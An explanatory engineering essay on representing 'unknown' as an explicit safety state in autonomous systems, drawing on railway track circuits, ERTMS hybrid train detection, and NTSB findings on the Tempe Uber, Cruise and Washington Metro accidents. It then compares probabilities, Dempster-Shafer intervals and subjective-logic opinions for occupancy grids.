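# "Unknown" as an explicit safety state in autonomous systems, and how it differs from a probability

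## What it means for a system to record that it does not know

An autonomous system, such as a driverless train or a self-driving car, senses its surroundings and acts without waiting for a person. It often lacks the information it needs to call a situation safe, for example because a radio link has dropped or because the object ahead is of a kind its designers never listed. Engineers can express this lack of knowledge through a confidence score, a single number, usually from 0 to 1, that the system attaches to an estimate. Or they can give the system an unknown state, a recorded value meaning that it lacks the evidence to call a condition true or false, safe or unsafe. Railway engineers faced a version of this choice long before computers, when they designed the track circuit.

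### The track circuit

A track circuit uses the rails as wires. Engineers insulate a section of track from its neighbours, then connect a battery or other supply across the rails at one end and a relay (a switch worked by an electromagnet) at the other. While current flows through the relay, the magnet holds it up and the signal can show clear. When a train enters the section, its wheels and axles connect the two rails, so the current bypasses the relay, which drops and sets the signal to danger. *Track circuits explained* (Network Rail, 2019) points out that, strictly, the circuit detects the absence of a train. A cut cable, a blown fuse or a dead supply also stops current reaching the relay, so the system treats the section as occupied when it loses the evidence that the section is clear.

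William Robinson, the American engineer who patented this arrangement in 1872, had first built the opposite. The American Railway Association's *The Invention of the Track Circuit* (1922), a memorial volume drawn largely from Robinson's own account, describes the system he installed at Kinzua, Pennsylvania, in 1870. Passing wheels pressed a lever that closed a circuit and set the signal to danger, and a second lever further along cleared it. The railway was satisfied, but Robinson looked for faults and found serious ones. If a train broke in two, the front half cleared the signal while the rear half was still on the line. A train coming in from a siding never touched the first lever. If a wire broke or the battery failed, the signal showed all clear. Robinson concluded that gravity should pull the signal to danger and that the current should hold it at safe.

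US regulation now requires the same thing. Section 236.205 of *Part 236* of the Code of Federal Regulations (government online copy, current to June 2026) covers signals that govern entry to a block, a stretch of track that trains normally occupy one at a time. Such a signal must display its "most restrictive aspect", usually a red light, when a train occupies the block or a switch is out of position. It must do the same when the track relay loses current or the signal's control circuit loses power, whatever the cause.

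### Merging the unknown, or keeping it

Robinson's signal of 1870 treated unknown as safe. His closed circuit of 1872 treated every unknown as dangerous, a rule called the restrictive default. The two have very different consequences for passengers, but both are forms of collapse, the replacement of an unknown with a definite value or a single number, so that later parts of the system cannot tell that anything was unknown. Because a relay has only two positions, nothing wired to it can distinguish a stolen cable from a train. The remaining option is to keep unknown as a third value, alongside clear and occupied.

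The restrictive default causes delays, but it has served railways well, largely because a train can easily reach a safe state. A safe state is a condition that a system can enter and stay in without unreasonable risk, which for a train means standing still. An aircraft in flight has no safe state that is as easy to reach.

The default also misses some failures, because it only catches those that take current away from the relay. If rust or crushed leaves coat the rails, the wheels may not connect them, and the relay stays up even with a train standing on the section. Part 236 allows for this in section 236.51. A railway does not break the rule when sand, rust, dirt or grease stops a train from registering, though it must take adequate precautions where it knows of the condition. A restrictive default only covers failures that its designers made produce the same output as danger, so a circuit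 designed to merge unknown with dangerous can merge it with safe when the rails are rusty.

A third value also helps a signaller decide what to do next. Suppose the panel shows a section as occupied. If a train is there, the signaller should wait for it to leave. If a fuse has blown, waiting will not help. Somebody has to send a technician, and trains can meanwhile pass at low speed under manual control. With only two values, the panel light is the same in both cases, so the signaller cannot tell which response is needed.

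Sydney Trains' *NGE 220 Unreliable track-circuit operation* (2018) makes this distinction by prescribing different actions for a circuit that fails to detect a train and one that reports a train where there is none. If a circuit misses a train, the signaller must set the controlled signals into the affected blocks to stop and apply blocking facilities, which guard against someone clearing the signals by mistake. The signaller must also tell the network controller, ensure that nobody uses the affected equipment until a maintenance representative has tested and certified it, and "block work" the traffic, which means that people keep the trains apart instead of the circuit. After a false detection, the signaller must also have the circuit certified, but in the meantime trains may run under either manual block working or the procedure for passing a signal at stop. It makes sense to treat false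 detections less strictly because they delay trains, while a missed train can result in two trains on the same track.

The circuit cannot indicate when it has failed to detect a train, so the rule relies on outside evidence. Once a qualified worker reports a circuit as suspect, the signaller must treat it as unreliable. The signaller must do the same, even without a report, if no train has crossed the circuit for 72 hours, unless the responsible engineer has set another period. The rule does not explain the 72-hour limit, but the likely reason is rust on unused rails. Doubt can also concern the vehicle. Metro Trains Sydney's *MWT 316 Track Vehicles* (2025) requires manual block working for any track vehicle that does not reliably operate the detection devices, with all points secured before it moves. Each of these rules provides a third value in the rulebook and the signaller's mind, although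 the relay still has only two positions.

### Unknown as a state of the track

A newer European design puts the third value into the software. The ERTMS Users Group's *ERTMS/ETCS Hybrid Train Detection* (2026) sets out principles for lines where trains report their own positions by radio and the railway keeps only a few physical detectors beside the track. (ERTMS, the European Rail Traffic Management System, is a common set of signalling standards.) The control system divides each long physical section into virtual sub-sections and assigns each sub-section one of four states. "Free" means it is certain that no train is there. "Occupied" means a train has reported itself there and nothing is following close behind it. "Ambiguous" means a train has reported itself there but another vehicle may be standing behind it. "Unknown" means no train has reported itself there but the sub-section may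 not be free.

Each radio message from a train restarts a "mute timer". The suggested setting in the principles is at least 22 seconds, so that a brief dropout does no harm. If the timer runs out, the sub-section under the train becomes unknown. So do the sub-sections ahead that the train already has permission to enter, as far as the next train, provided the physical detectors show that stretch of track as occupied. The silent train could be anywhere in that range. As time passes, the unknown state spreads to neighbouring track rather than clearing, since a vehicle out of contact may roll or reverse. Further timers control this spread.

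Ending the unknown state takes evidence. The physical detectors may report that the whole section is clear. The silent train may regain radio contact and report that it is complete and has not changed length, which frees the sub-sections behind it as long as no other train could have entered them. Or the controller may send a second train, already confirmed as complete, through at caution, a procedure known as sweeping. Each unknown sub-section becomes occupied as that train enters and free as it leaves. Sweeping does not work on an ambiguous sub-section, because the first train to leave would mark the track free with the sweeping train still on it. Unknown and ambiguous sub-sections therefore need different remedies, which is a good reason to keep the two states separate.

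Under the same document, only "free" needs to be distinguished from the other states for authorising train movements, and even for the traffic controller's display. A railway can treat the other three states as occupied. *The Hybrid ERTMS/ETCS Level 3 Case Study* (Hoang, Butler and Reichl, 2018) restated an earlier version of the principles as numbered requirements for researchers in formal verification, and it kept this one. "Unknown" therefore adds nothing to the restrictive default when the railway is deciding whether a train may enter, but it becomes useful afterwards, in recovery.

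### Where unknowns come from

Ignorance reaches a system by several routes. Six of them recur, and the railway supplies an example of each:

- Not observed: a radio-based control system restarts after a crash and holds no position for any train in its area.
- Out of date: a train last reported its position before its radio fell silent, and it may have moved since.
- Invalid: a driver confirms by hand that the train is complete, but on most lines that confirmation falls short of the required safety level.
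- Contradictory: the track detectors register a vehicle on a section where no train has reported itself.
- Not yet decidable: a train has just entered the area, and until it has passed a detector boundary and the section behind it has cleared, nobody can rule out a wagon following it.
- Outside the model: a broken rail makes a section read as occupied, but the four states describe only trains, so after a sweep every sub-section reads free with the rail still broken.

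These categories can overlap (a silent radio leaves a train unobserved and its last position report out of date), but the differences matter in practice. Waiting may settle a question that is not yet decidable, but it makes an old position report more out of date. The broken rail is troubling because having an unknown state does not protect the system against it. The ERTMS Users Group knows of the problem and leaves the precautions to each railway. A self-driving car can have the same problem without any such warning, as when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

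Engineers also sort uncertainty by its relation to a model. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (Gansch and Adee, 2023) distinguishes three kinds and illustrates them with an imaginary universe of two planets. Aleatoric uncertainty (the paper uses "aleatory") comes from chance. A model that gives only the odds of finding a planet in a certain region leaves its exact position uncertain, and more data will not change that while the model stays the same. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge within a model. The odds are estimated from a limited number of sightings, and more sightings improve the estimate. Ontological uncertainty comes from things the model does not contain. If a third planet is pulling on the other two, refining a two-planet model will not correct it, and someone has to rebuild the model.

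Most of the railway examples above are epistemic, since a fresh report or a working detector would settle them. The broken rail is the closest to ontological uncertainty because the four-state model has no place for it, but it is not a pure case, since the designers knew that rails could break.

### A first-class unknown, and the case for a number

An unknown state can exist on paper and still do very little. It helps to have a word for one that does its job, and "first-class" will serve. Programmers use the word for things that a program can handle directly: Tueno Fotso, Frappier and colleagues (2018), in *SysML/KAOS Domain Models and B System Specifications*, call certain properties "first-class citizens" of their modelling language and add that the language therefore represents them explicitly. "First-class unknown" is not a standard term in safety engineering. As a working definition,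 an unknown state is first-class if it meets five conditions:

1. The system can store it as a value of its own.
2. Each component passes it on to the components that depend on it.
3. It triggers a response of its own.
4. It ends only on new evidence.
5. Engineers log it and test it.

A track relay fails the first condition. Hybrid Train Detection clearly meets the first, third and fourth. Whether it meets the second depends on the builder. If a railway shows its controllers only "free" and "occupied", they can't see when the state is unknown, and they are in the same position as the signaller with the blown fuse.

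A probability can also represent an unknown explicitly, so none of this yet shows that a probability would do worse. Gansch and Adee use one this way in a safety analysis of a camera that recognises only cars and pedestrians. They give the real object a 0.6 chance of being a car, 0.3 of being a pedestrian and 0.1 of being something unknown. They also estimate that the camera returns "none" for 4.5% of cars and pedestrians and for 70% of unknown objects. If the camera returns "none", Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence) raises the chance of an unknown object from 0.1 to about 0.63. Their figures for unknown objects add up to 0.9 instead of 1, presumably by mistake, but correcting this only raises the result to about 0.66.

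A defender of probabilities could add that the model can include "the circuit has failed" as a possibility next to "a train is there", assign a loss to each mistake, and choose the action with the lowest expected loss. Such a system would also send for the technician, and it would weigh the delay against the danger, which a bare "unknown" cannot do. The weakness of this approach is that the 0.1 is a judgement, because by definition nobody has counted the things that a model leaves out. After a few calculations, it looks just like a measured figure. Gansch and Adee combine their network with Dempster-Shafer theory, which can leave part of the evidence uncommitted between possibilities, so they evidently want more than a plain probability for at least some of this uncertainty.

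The question is therefore when a separate unknown state does something that a well-made probability does not. The quality of the probability matters because an unknown state that outperforms a badly calibrated confidence score may only show that the score was bad.

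## Finding where a system turns unknown into safe

Engineers who want a system to preserve "unknown" as a state must first find where it already turns unknown into safe. Designers usually introduce this problem through small conveniences that each look reasonable, such as a speed that starts at zero or an alarm that clears itself, rather than through a deliberate decision to treat ignorance as safety. Accident investigations are useful for studying these conveniences because investigators reconstruct which value each component passed on and what the machine then did.

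### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and a human operator sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the software's records from Uber and included a timeline of them in its *Vehicle Automation Report*.

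The system found objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", which meant an unknown object. It then used the label to predict where the object would go. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, received the "goal" of continuing along that lane, and the software combined this goal with the object's earlier positions, its tracking history, to generate possible paths. Three rules covered cases where the software had less to go on:

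- An object labelled "other" received no goal. The software treated its current position as fixed, and did not count it as a possible obstacle unless it lay directly in the car's path.
- When an object's label changed, the software stopped using its tracking history.
- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk received no goal either. The software could still predict a crossing from her measured speed, but only while it kept labelling her a pedestrian.

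It never did label her a pedestrian. She was walking from left to right across the road, and the car was approaching in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph. The records run as follows:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
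| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between static and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The radar estimated her speed when it first detected her. When the lidar picked her up 0.4 seconds later, the software handled her as a new object with no history. It could not determine her velocity, so it in effect treated it as zero and predicted that she would stay where she was.

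For the next few seconds, the software switched between two wrong predictions. Each time it changed her label, it discarded her history and treated her as static again. Whenever it kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" long enough to build up some history, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane with the traffic. Neither prediction had her crossing the road, although her successive positions showed that she was.

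At 1.5 seconds she was partly in the car's lane, and the software again labelled her "other" and static. It planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards. By 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked, and the software registered an emergency for the first time.

### One second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g), or for deceleration to increase faster than 5 metres per second cubed. When the software detected one, it held back its planned braking for one second. During that second it could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. Uber told investigators that it had introduced this "action suppression" because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. According to the NTSB's final report on the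 crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the operator received no alert when this delay began.

When the second ended, the software would apply its maximum permitted braking only if that could still prevent the collision, and by then it could not. With 0.2 seconds left, the system sounded an alert and started to plan a gradual slowdown. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

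Action suppression also turns unknown into safe. After the software detected a hazard that might be false, the brakes behaved for one second as if there were no hazard. The NTSB accepted that a momentary delay may be reasonable in an experimental system that is bound to make errors, but it objected to combining the delay with a design that would not brake merely to soften an impact.

However, the delay probably mattered less than the earlier predictions. Braking could build up at no more than 5 metres per second cubed, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum, and only 1.2 seconds remained when the emergency began. Braking immediately under those limits would have slowed the car by perhaps 8 mph. By then, the software had tracked the woman for more than four seconds without predicting that she would cross.

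### A label without a protective response

"Other" meets several of the conditions for a first-class unknown, but it fails the requirement to trigger a protective response. The software stored it as a separate value, passed it to the part that predicted paths, and logged it, which let investigators reconstruct the sequence. The label also triggered a distinct response, but one that treated the objects the software had identified least well with the least caution. The software predicted that they would not move and, in most positions, disregarded them.

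The label also covered only part of what was unknown. The software had no information about what the woman was, how fast she was moving or where she was going, and the label recorded only the first of these gaps. The software set her speed to zero and treated her as staying where she was. An engineer who checked only whether the system could represent an unknown object would have found that it could, and might not have checked further.

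None of this proves that a separate unknown state works better than a probability. A tracker that kept a spread of possible velocities, even when the object's label changed, would have included a crossing path in its predictions from the start, without any label for unknown objects. The crash is evidence against replacing missing information with a value that implies safety, and both designs can avoid doing that.

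Braking for every unidentified object would be impractical. City streets are full of things that a classifier may fail to identify, and Uber's worry about false alarms was legitimate. But the software could have responded more moderately by predicting the path of an "other" object from its recorded positions.

Uber's later changes went in that direction. When it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, the software kept an object's earlier positions after relabelling it and used them to predict its path. It could also predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber had removed action suppression in stages, allowed emergency braking even when it would only reduce the force of a crash, and raised the limit on how quickly braking could increase, from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed. It told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased. That is encouraging, but by then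 Uber was testing the cars at no more than 25 mph, down from 45.

Uber also simulated the crash with a September 2018 version of its software. According to Uber, the new version would have identified the woman as a pedestrian about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It would have predicted her crossing, started braking more than 4 seconds before that impact and avoided her. The new version also included other changes. Because the simulated result depends on the software recognising her, it is little evidence of how the new version would treat someone it still could not identify.

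### What else caused the crash

The label "other" was one weakness among many, and the NTSB did not name it in its statement of probable cause. It attributed the crash to the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. The phone was streaming a television show, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. The investigators calculated that an attentive driver had time to stop. When the car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, the pedestrian was in plain view about 243 feet ahead, and full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car before it reached her.

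The NTSB listed several contributing causes:

- Uber's risk assessment was inadequate.
- Uber supervised its operators poorly and had no adequate measures against complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The NTSB attributed this, and the poor risk assessment, to an inadequate safety culture.
- The pedestrian, whose blood contained methamphetamine, crossed away from a crosswalk.
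- Arizona's transport department did not oversee automated vehicle testing sufficiently.

Uber had also removed two safeguards. In autumn 2017 it cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. It also set the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking to switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving, partly because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its own braking active. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulations assumed perfect sensors.

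The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* records that, at the time of the crash, Uber's test unit had a technical team for system safety but no formal safety plan and no separate operational safety division. The unit's training prepared operators for jaywalkers, but its software had no goal for a pedestrian crossing mid-block. A formal hazard review would have had a good chance of exposing that mismatch.

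### A misread collision in San Francisco

In Tempe, the software at least recorded that it had not identified the object. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, acted on a definite but wrong answer. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which braked, struck her and stopped. The Cruise car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

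Cruise explained the second movement in a recall notice filed with the US road safety regulator the following month. The software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and it was programmed to move the car out of traffic after that type of crash. Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to examine the crash, also concluded that the car had misidentified the type of collision.

A search for missing values would not have found this fault, because "side impact" is an ordinary log entry. Auditors therefore have to check what evidence supports a value and what happens if the value is wrong. Pulling over is safe only if nobody is under the car or in front of it, and a side impact does not show that. The car had already stopped, and staying there was safer until somebody could check.

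### A train that disappeared in Washington

A track circuit is built to report danger when it loses its signal. On 22 June 2009, a circuit on Washington's Metrorail network reported a section as clear while a train was standing on it. Another train hit it from behind near Fort Totten station, killing nine people, including the moving train's operator. The NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) traces the error to the circuit's electronics.

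Metrorail's circuits used a coded signal instead of a plain current. In the faulty circuit, the transmitter also produced a stray oscillation that leaked to the receiver through the metal equipment rack, where the train's wheels could not divert it. The receiver accepted this as the real signal and held the relay up. The restrictive default protects against a missing signal, so it did not take effect when a false signal replaced the real one.

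The loss of detection led the equipment on one train to stop it and the equipment controlling the train behind to let that train proceed. The control system sent speed commands only to sections that read as occupied, so the undetected train received none. Its equipment treated the absence of a command as 0 mph, and it stopped. The train behind also briefly received a command of 0 mph, but after 39 seconds its command returned to 55 mph, the maximum for that stretch. The NTSB explained that if the circuit had detected the stopped train, the system should have sent the train behind it speed commands that kept the two apart.

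The system calculated speed commands without using past occupancy, so the fact that a train had entered the section and not come out did not affect them. As with the discarded tracking history in Tempe, the earlier positions contradicted the current value, but the part of the system that controlled speed did not use them.

Metrorail's central computer compared occupancy over time and raised an alarm when a track section seemed to read clear with a train on it. It raised about 3,000 of these alarms a week, plus about 5,000 for sections that read occupied with no train present. Metrorail classed both kinds as minor. If nobody acknowledged a minor alarm within 60 seconds, the computer acknowledged and deleted it, although a symbol marking the faulty circuit could stay on the controllers' screens. If every sign of a train vanished for 30 seconds, the computer removed the train from the display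 without an alarm. This was meant to clear "ghost" trains created by flickering circuits, and the computer deleted more than 1,000 of them a week.

The circuit had missed almost every train in the five days since a crew replaced one of its components on 17 June. Most trains lost their speed commands on entering the section, coasted through and received commands again on the other side. The train that was struck had been slowing repeatedly behind another train and stopped with its whole length inside the faulty section.

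Engineers at the transit authority had seen a similar failure in 2005, when two operators had to brake by hand to avoid trains that a circuit near Rosslyn station had stopped detecting. The authority then introduced a better test, which included placing a dummy axle across the middle of the section as well as near one end. After the 2009 collision, none of the technicians the NTSB asked about the test knew of it. The NTSB included both the faulty electronics and the authority's failure to adopt the test across the network in the probable cause. It also blamed the authority's lack of a safety culture, poor maintenance and monitoring, the manufacturer's failure to supply an adequate maintenance plan, and weak outside oversight.

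### Carrying out the audit

An audit can start from each value that lets the machine proceed, such as "section clear" or "no obstacle in path", and work backwards through the components that produce it. For each component, the engineer asks what it outputs if its input is missing, late, contradictory or of an unfamiliar kind. If the output is the same as in the safe case, that component turns unknown into safe. The engineer then has to work forwards to every component that uses the value, because two components can interpret the same gap differently, as happened on the Washington trains.

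For the Tempe software, this method finds at least four points:

- An undetermined velocity became zero.
- A change of label removed the object's history.
- An unknown object outside the car's path did not count as an obstacle.
- A hazard that might be false led to a second without braking.

All four were design rules, so someone could have found them by reading the design. Nobody intended the leak through the Washington equipment rack, so an engineer would have had to find it through testing or in the logs.

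Searching the logs for records that cannot both be true, such as an object marked "static" whose position keeps changing, is more productive than searching for reported faults alone. The Uber system reported no sensor or system failure on the night of the crash. After the 2005 incident, Metrorail's engineers built a check for such contradictions, which they called the "3-second rule". A four-car train cannot completely leave one section within three seconds of entering the next, so if the first section reads clear sooner than that, its circuit has stopped detecting a train that is still there.

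The rule could have exposed problems much earlier. When the authority reviewed its data, it found that the Rosslyn circuit had intermittently failed to detect trains since at least October 1988, the earliest date for which it had records. But the check generally finds only failures that occur while a real train is on the circuit, and some of the circuits it flagged in 2009 turned out not to have the fault. The engineers recommended running the check every month, but an official told the NTSB that he could find no record that anyone had.

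The form of the log affects what an audit can find. Metrorail's historical files recorded a value only when it changed, plus an hourly snapshot of every value. In such a file, a track section that is truly clear looks the same as one whose report has frozen at "clear". To tell them apart, engineers need the time of each reading and the raw measurement behind it, as well as the final value.

The table below lists six common ways a system turns unknown into safe. The examples for default values, dropped objects and timeouts come from Tempe and Washington, and the other three are hypothetical.

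| Pattern | How an unknown becomes reassuring | Sign in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Default value | The software fills a gap with a stock value. In Tempe, an undetermined velocity became "static". | The same exact value appears whenever a measurement is missing, or a "static" object has changing positions. |
| Last value held | A sensor stops sending, and its last reading of "clear" stays in use. | A reading stays identical to the last digit while the vehicle moves, or its timestamp grows old while other components still use it. |
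| Dropped object | The software deletes an object that it can no longer detect. In Washington, a train that vanished for 30 seconds left the display without an alarm. | An object's record ends in the middle of the sensor's view, a new object starts close to where an old one ended, or a section reads clear before the train could have left it. |
| Low score filtered out | A detector gives a possible pedestrian a score of 0.3, and a cut-off of 0.5 removes it before the route planner receives it. | Raw detections recur in one place, with no matching object in the planner's records. |
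| Empty list read as "nothing there" | A detector crashes and returns no objects, and the planner treats the road as free. | The number of objects falls to zero at once in a busy scene, often beside an error or a gap in the detector's own log. |
| Timeout read as success | Nobody answers a request, and the system marks it as settled. In Washington, the computer acknowledged minor alarms after 60 seconds. | Many acknowledgements arrive at exactly the time limit, with no reply from a person or component. |

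## Choosing between a probability, an interval and a third value

An engineer who finds a point where a system turns unknown into safe must choose what the system should store there instead. The options are a single probability, an interval that bounds the probability, or a named third value such as "unknown". Robotics researchers have tried all three on the same kind of map, which makes them easier to compare.

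### The occupancy grid

An occupancy grid divides the ground around a robot into small cells and stores the probability that each cell is occupied. Hans Moravec and Alberto Elfes introduced it in 1985, according to lecture slides from the University of Washington. Van Kempen, Lampe and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Simulation-based End-to-End Learning Framework for Evidential Occupancy Grid Mapping* that a grid does not depend on recognising what kind of object is there. The woman in Tempe would have occupied cells in such a grid whatever label the software gave her.

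Each sensor reading changes a cell's probability p through Bayes' rule. Most software stores the probability as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the cell is occupied:

L = log(p / (1 − p))

In this form, the software updates a cell by adding a weight for each reading. *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule* (Berlenko and Krinkin, 2026) uses a weight of +2 when a laser beam hits something in the cell and −0.5 when a beam passes through. One hit raises a cell from L = 0, a probability of 0.5, to L = 2, a probability of 0.88. If four later beams pass through the cell, L returns to 0 and the probability to exactly 0.5.

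A cell that no beam has reached usually has a probability of 0.5 too. *Active Mapping of Underwater Litter Using Camera-Sonar Fusion* (2026) gives 0.5 as a possible starting value when there is no prior information, and *Beyond Line of Sight* (2026), which combines the views of several connected vehicles, defines an unknown cell as one with a probability of 0.5. *Action-Aware Pro-Active Safe Exploration for Mobile Robot Mapping* (2025) derives free, occupied and unknown regions from this single probability. The number therefore covers both a cell that nobody has observed and a cell with contradictory evidence, an objection that Lampe, van Kempen and colleagues (2020) raise in *Reducing Uncertainty by Fusing Dynamic Occupancy Grid Maps*. The unobserved cell needs to be observed, but the other has already been observed several times, and another observation may not resolve the contradiction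 if it comes from a moving object or a misaligned sensor.

### Masses and intervals

Dempster-Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, distinguishes the two cases. It divides one unit of belief mass between "occupied", "free" and "either", where "either" represents evidence that does not favour one state over the other. An unseen cell has all its mass on "either".

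The belief in "occupied" is the mass committed to it. Its plausibility is all the mass that does not contradict it, which is the mass on "occupied" plus the mass on "either". Together, these two numbers form an interval. If a system needs a single probability, the pignistic transform (from the Latin for a bet) splits the mass on "either" equally:

probability of occupied = mass on "occupied" + ½ × mass on "either"

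Dempster's combination rule merges two pieces of evidence. It multiplies each mass in the first by each mass in the second and assigns the product to whatever the two have in common. The product of "occupied" and "either" goes to "occupied", for example. "Occupied" and "free" have nothing in common, so their product counts toward the conflict, K. The rule removes the conflict and divides the remaining masses by 1 − K so that they add up to 1 again.

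Suppose one sensor reports (0.6, 0, 0.4) for a cell and another reports (0, 0.6, 0.4). The conflict is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. "Occupied" receives 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, "free" receives the same, and "either" receives 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Dividing each by 1 − 0.36 = 0.64 gives (0.375, 0.375, 0.25). The table compares this cell with an unseen one and with one that has received the same contradictory pair of reports twice.

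| Evidence | Masses (occupied, free, either) | Interval for "occupied" | Pignistic probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0, 1) | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| One contradictory pair | (0.375, 0.375, 0.25) | 0.375 to 0.625 | 0.5 |
| Two contradictory pairs | (0.457, 0.457, 0.087) | 0.457 to 0.543 | 0.5 |

The interval separates the unseen cell from the others, but it narrows as contradictions accumulate. Berlenko and Krinkin prove that under Dempster's rule, any informative reading reduces the mass on "either", whether or not it agrees with earlier readings. The width of the interval therefore shows how little evidence there is. To detect conflict, a system has to also check K or look for a narrow interval near the middle.

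Yager's rule is an alternative that moves the conflict into "either" instead of removing it. For the first contradictory pair, it would give (0.24, 0.24, 0.52) and an interval from 0.24 to 0.76. This is more cautious, but it again merges conflict with missing evidence, at least partly.

### Counts, opinions and sets of probabilities

A Bayesian can also separate the two cases by storing a distribution over the probability. Suppose something occupies a patch of a pedestrian crossing part of the time, and a system has to estimate how often. It can start with Beta(1,1), which treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If it then finds the patch occupied 49 times and free 49 times, the distribution becomes Beta(50,50). Both distributions have a mean of 0.5, but the central 95% of Beta(1,1) runs from 0.025 to 0.975, and that of Beta(50,50) from about 0.40 to 0.60. A single new sighting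 would raise the mean of Beta(1,1) to 0.67, but that of Beta(50,50) only to 0.505. *Confidence-rich grid mapping* (2020) applies a similar idea to robot maps by storing a distribution in each cell.

Audun Jøsang's subjective logic connects these distributions with belief masses. An opinion about whether a cell is occupied consists of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1, and a base rate a, the probability to assume when there is no evidence. The opinion converts to a single probability as b + a × u. Van Kempen and colleagues, who train a neural network to output evidence of this kind, give the conversion from a distribution to an opinion. With two possible states, u is 2 divided by the sum of the two Beta parameters, so Beta(1,1) has an uncertainty of 1 and Beta(50,50) an uncertainty of 0.02.

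A third value can then come from cut-offs on the opinion. In *Self-Assessment of Evidential Grid Map Fusion for Robust Motion Planning*, Schumann, Wodtko and colleagues (2024) call a cell "unknown" if its uncertainty is above a threshold, and otherwise free, conflicting or occupied according to its probability. They keep "conflicting" separate because one cause, a laser sensor rotated a few degrees out of position, produces smaller errors as the vehicle gets closer. Their planner may therefore route the vehicle towards conflicting cells with a penalty, but the vehicle must not drive over them while the conflict lasts.

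In his theory of imprecise probabilities, Peter Walley argues that when the evidence does not support one exact probability, a system should use a set of probability distributions and report the lowest and highest probabilities they give an event. In one of his models, k sightings in n observations give an interval from k / (n + 2) to (k + 2) / (n + 2). With no observations, the interval runs from 0 to 1. With 49 sightings in 98 observations, it runs from 0.49 to 0.51, the same interval that subjective logic gives for Beta(50,50).

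For a two-state cell, these representations are closely related, and engineers can often convert one into another. The choice matters more once the system has to act or one component passes its result to another.

### An unseen cell with a 0.1% risk

The starting probability, or base rate, does not have to be 0.5. Suppose a car's designers know from past drives that something occupies one cell in 1,000 on a certain kind of road, so they set the base rate to 0.001. An unseen cell has an uncertainty of 1, so its single probability is 0 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.001. The next component receives "0.1% risk", though no sensor has observed the cell. It would receive the same number for a cell that the sensors had scanned repeatedly and found empty.

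If braking has a loss of 1 and a collision has a loss of 500, the expected loss from driving on is 0.001 × 500 = 0.5. This is less than the loss from braking, so a system that minimises expected loss drives on. A system that plans for the worst case uses the top of the unseen cell's interval, a probability of 1. The expected loss from driving on is then 500, so it brakes.

The worst-case system can proceed once the upper bound falls below 1/500, or 0.002. If each reading assigns 0.6 to "free" and 0.4 to "either", the bound is 0.0041 after six readings and 0.0016 after seven, so the car can enter after the seventh. But a cell behind a parked van may never receive seven readings, and a city street has many such cells.

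### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian would defend the decision to drive on. If the base rate is right, a car that drives into 1,000 such cells has one collision on average and loses 500, while a car that brakes for every cell loses 1,000. The worst-case rule loses more because it doesn't account for how rare obstacles are. Braking for every unseen cell also implicitly assumes that the probability of an obstacle is above 0.002, and a Bayesian would ask for evidence of that.

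The example also leaves out an option. Suppose the car can look first, at a cost of 0.1, with a sensor that always gives the right answer. It would then brake only if it found an obstacle. The expected loss is 0.1 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.101, well below the 0.5 for driving on. The calculation comes out differently for a cell that the car has already scanned if the remaining risk comes from objects its sensor cannot detect, because another look would add a cost and change nothing:

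| Action | Unseen cell | Scanned cell, where another look adds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 1 | 1 |
| Drive on | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Look, then decide | 0.101 | 0.6 |

Both cells have a probability of 0.001, yet the best action is to look in the first case and drive on in the second. The benefit of looking, called the value of information, is up to 0.499 here with a perfect sensor. Even if the sensor missed one obstacle in ten, looking first would have an expected loss of only about 0.151.

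A probability distribution combined with a sensor model can do much of what engineers want from a separate unknown state. With both, a car responds to an unseen cell differently from other cells until new evidence arrives.

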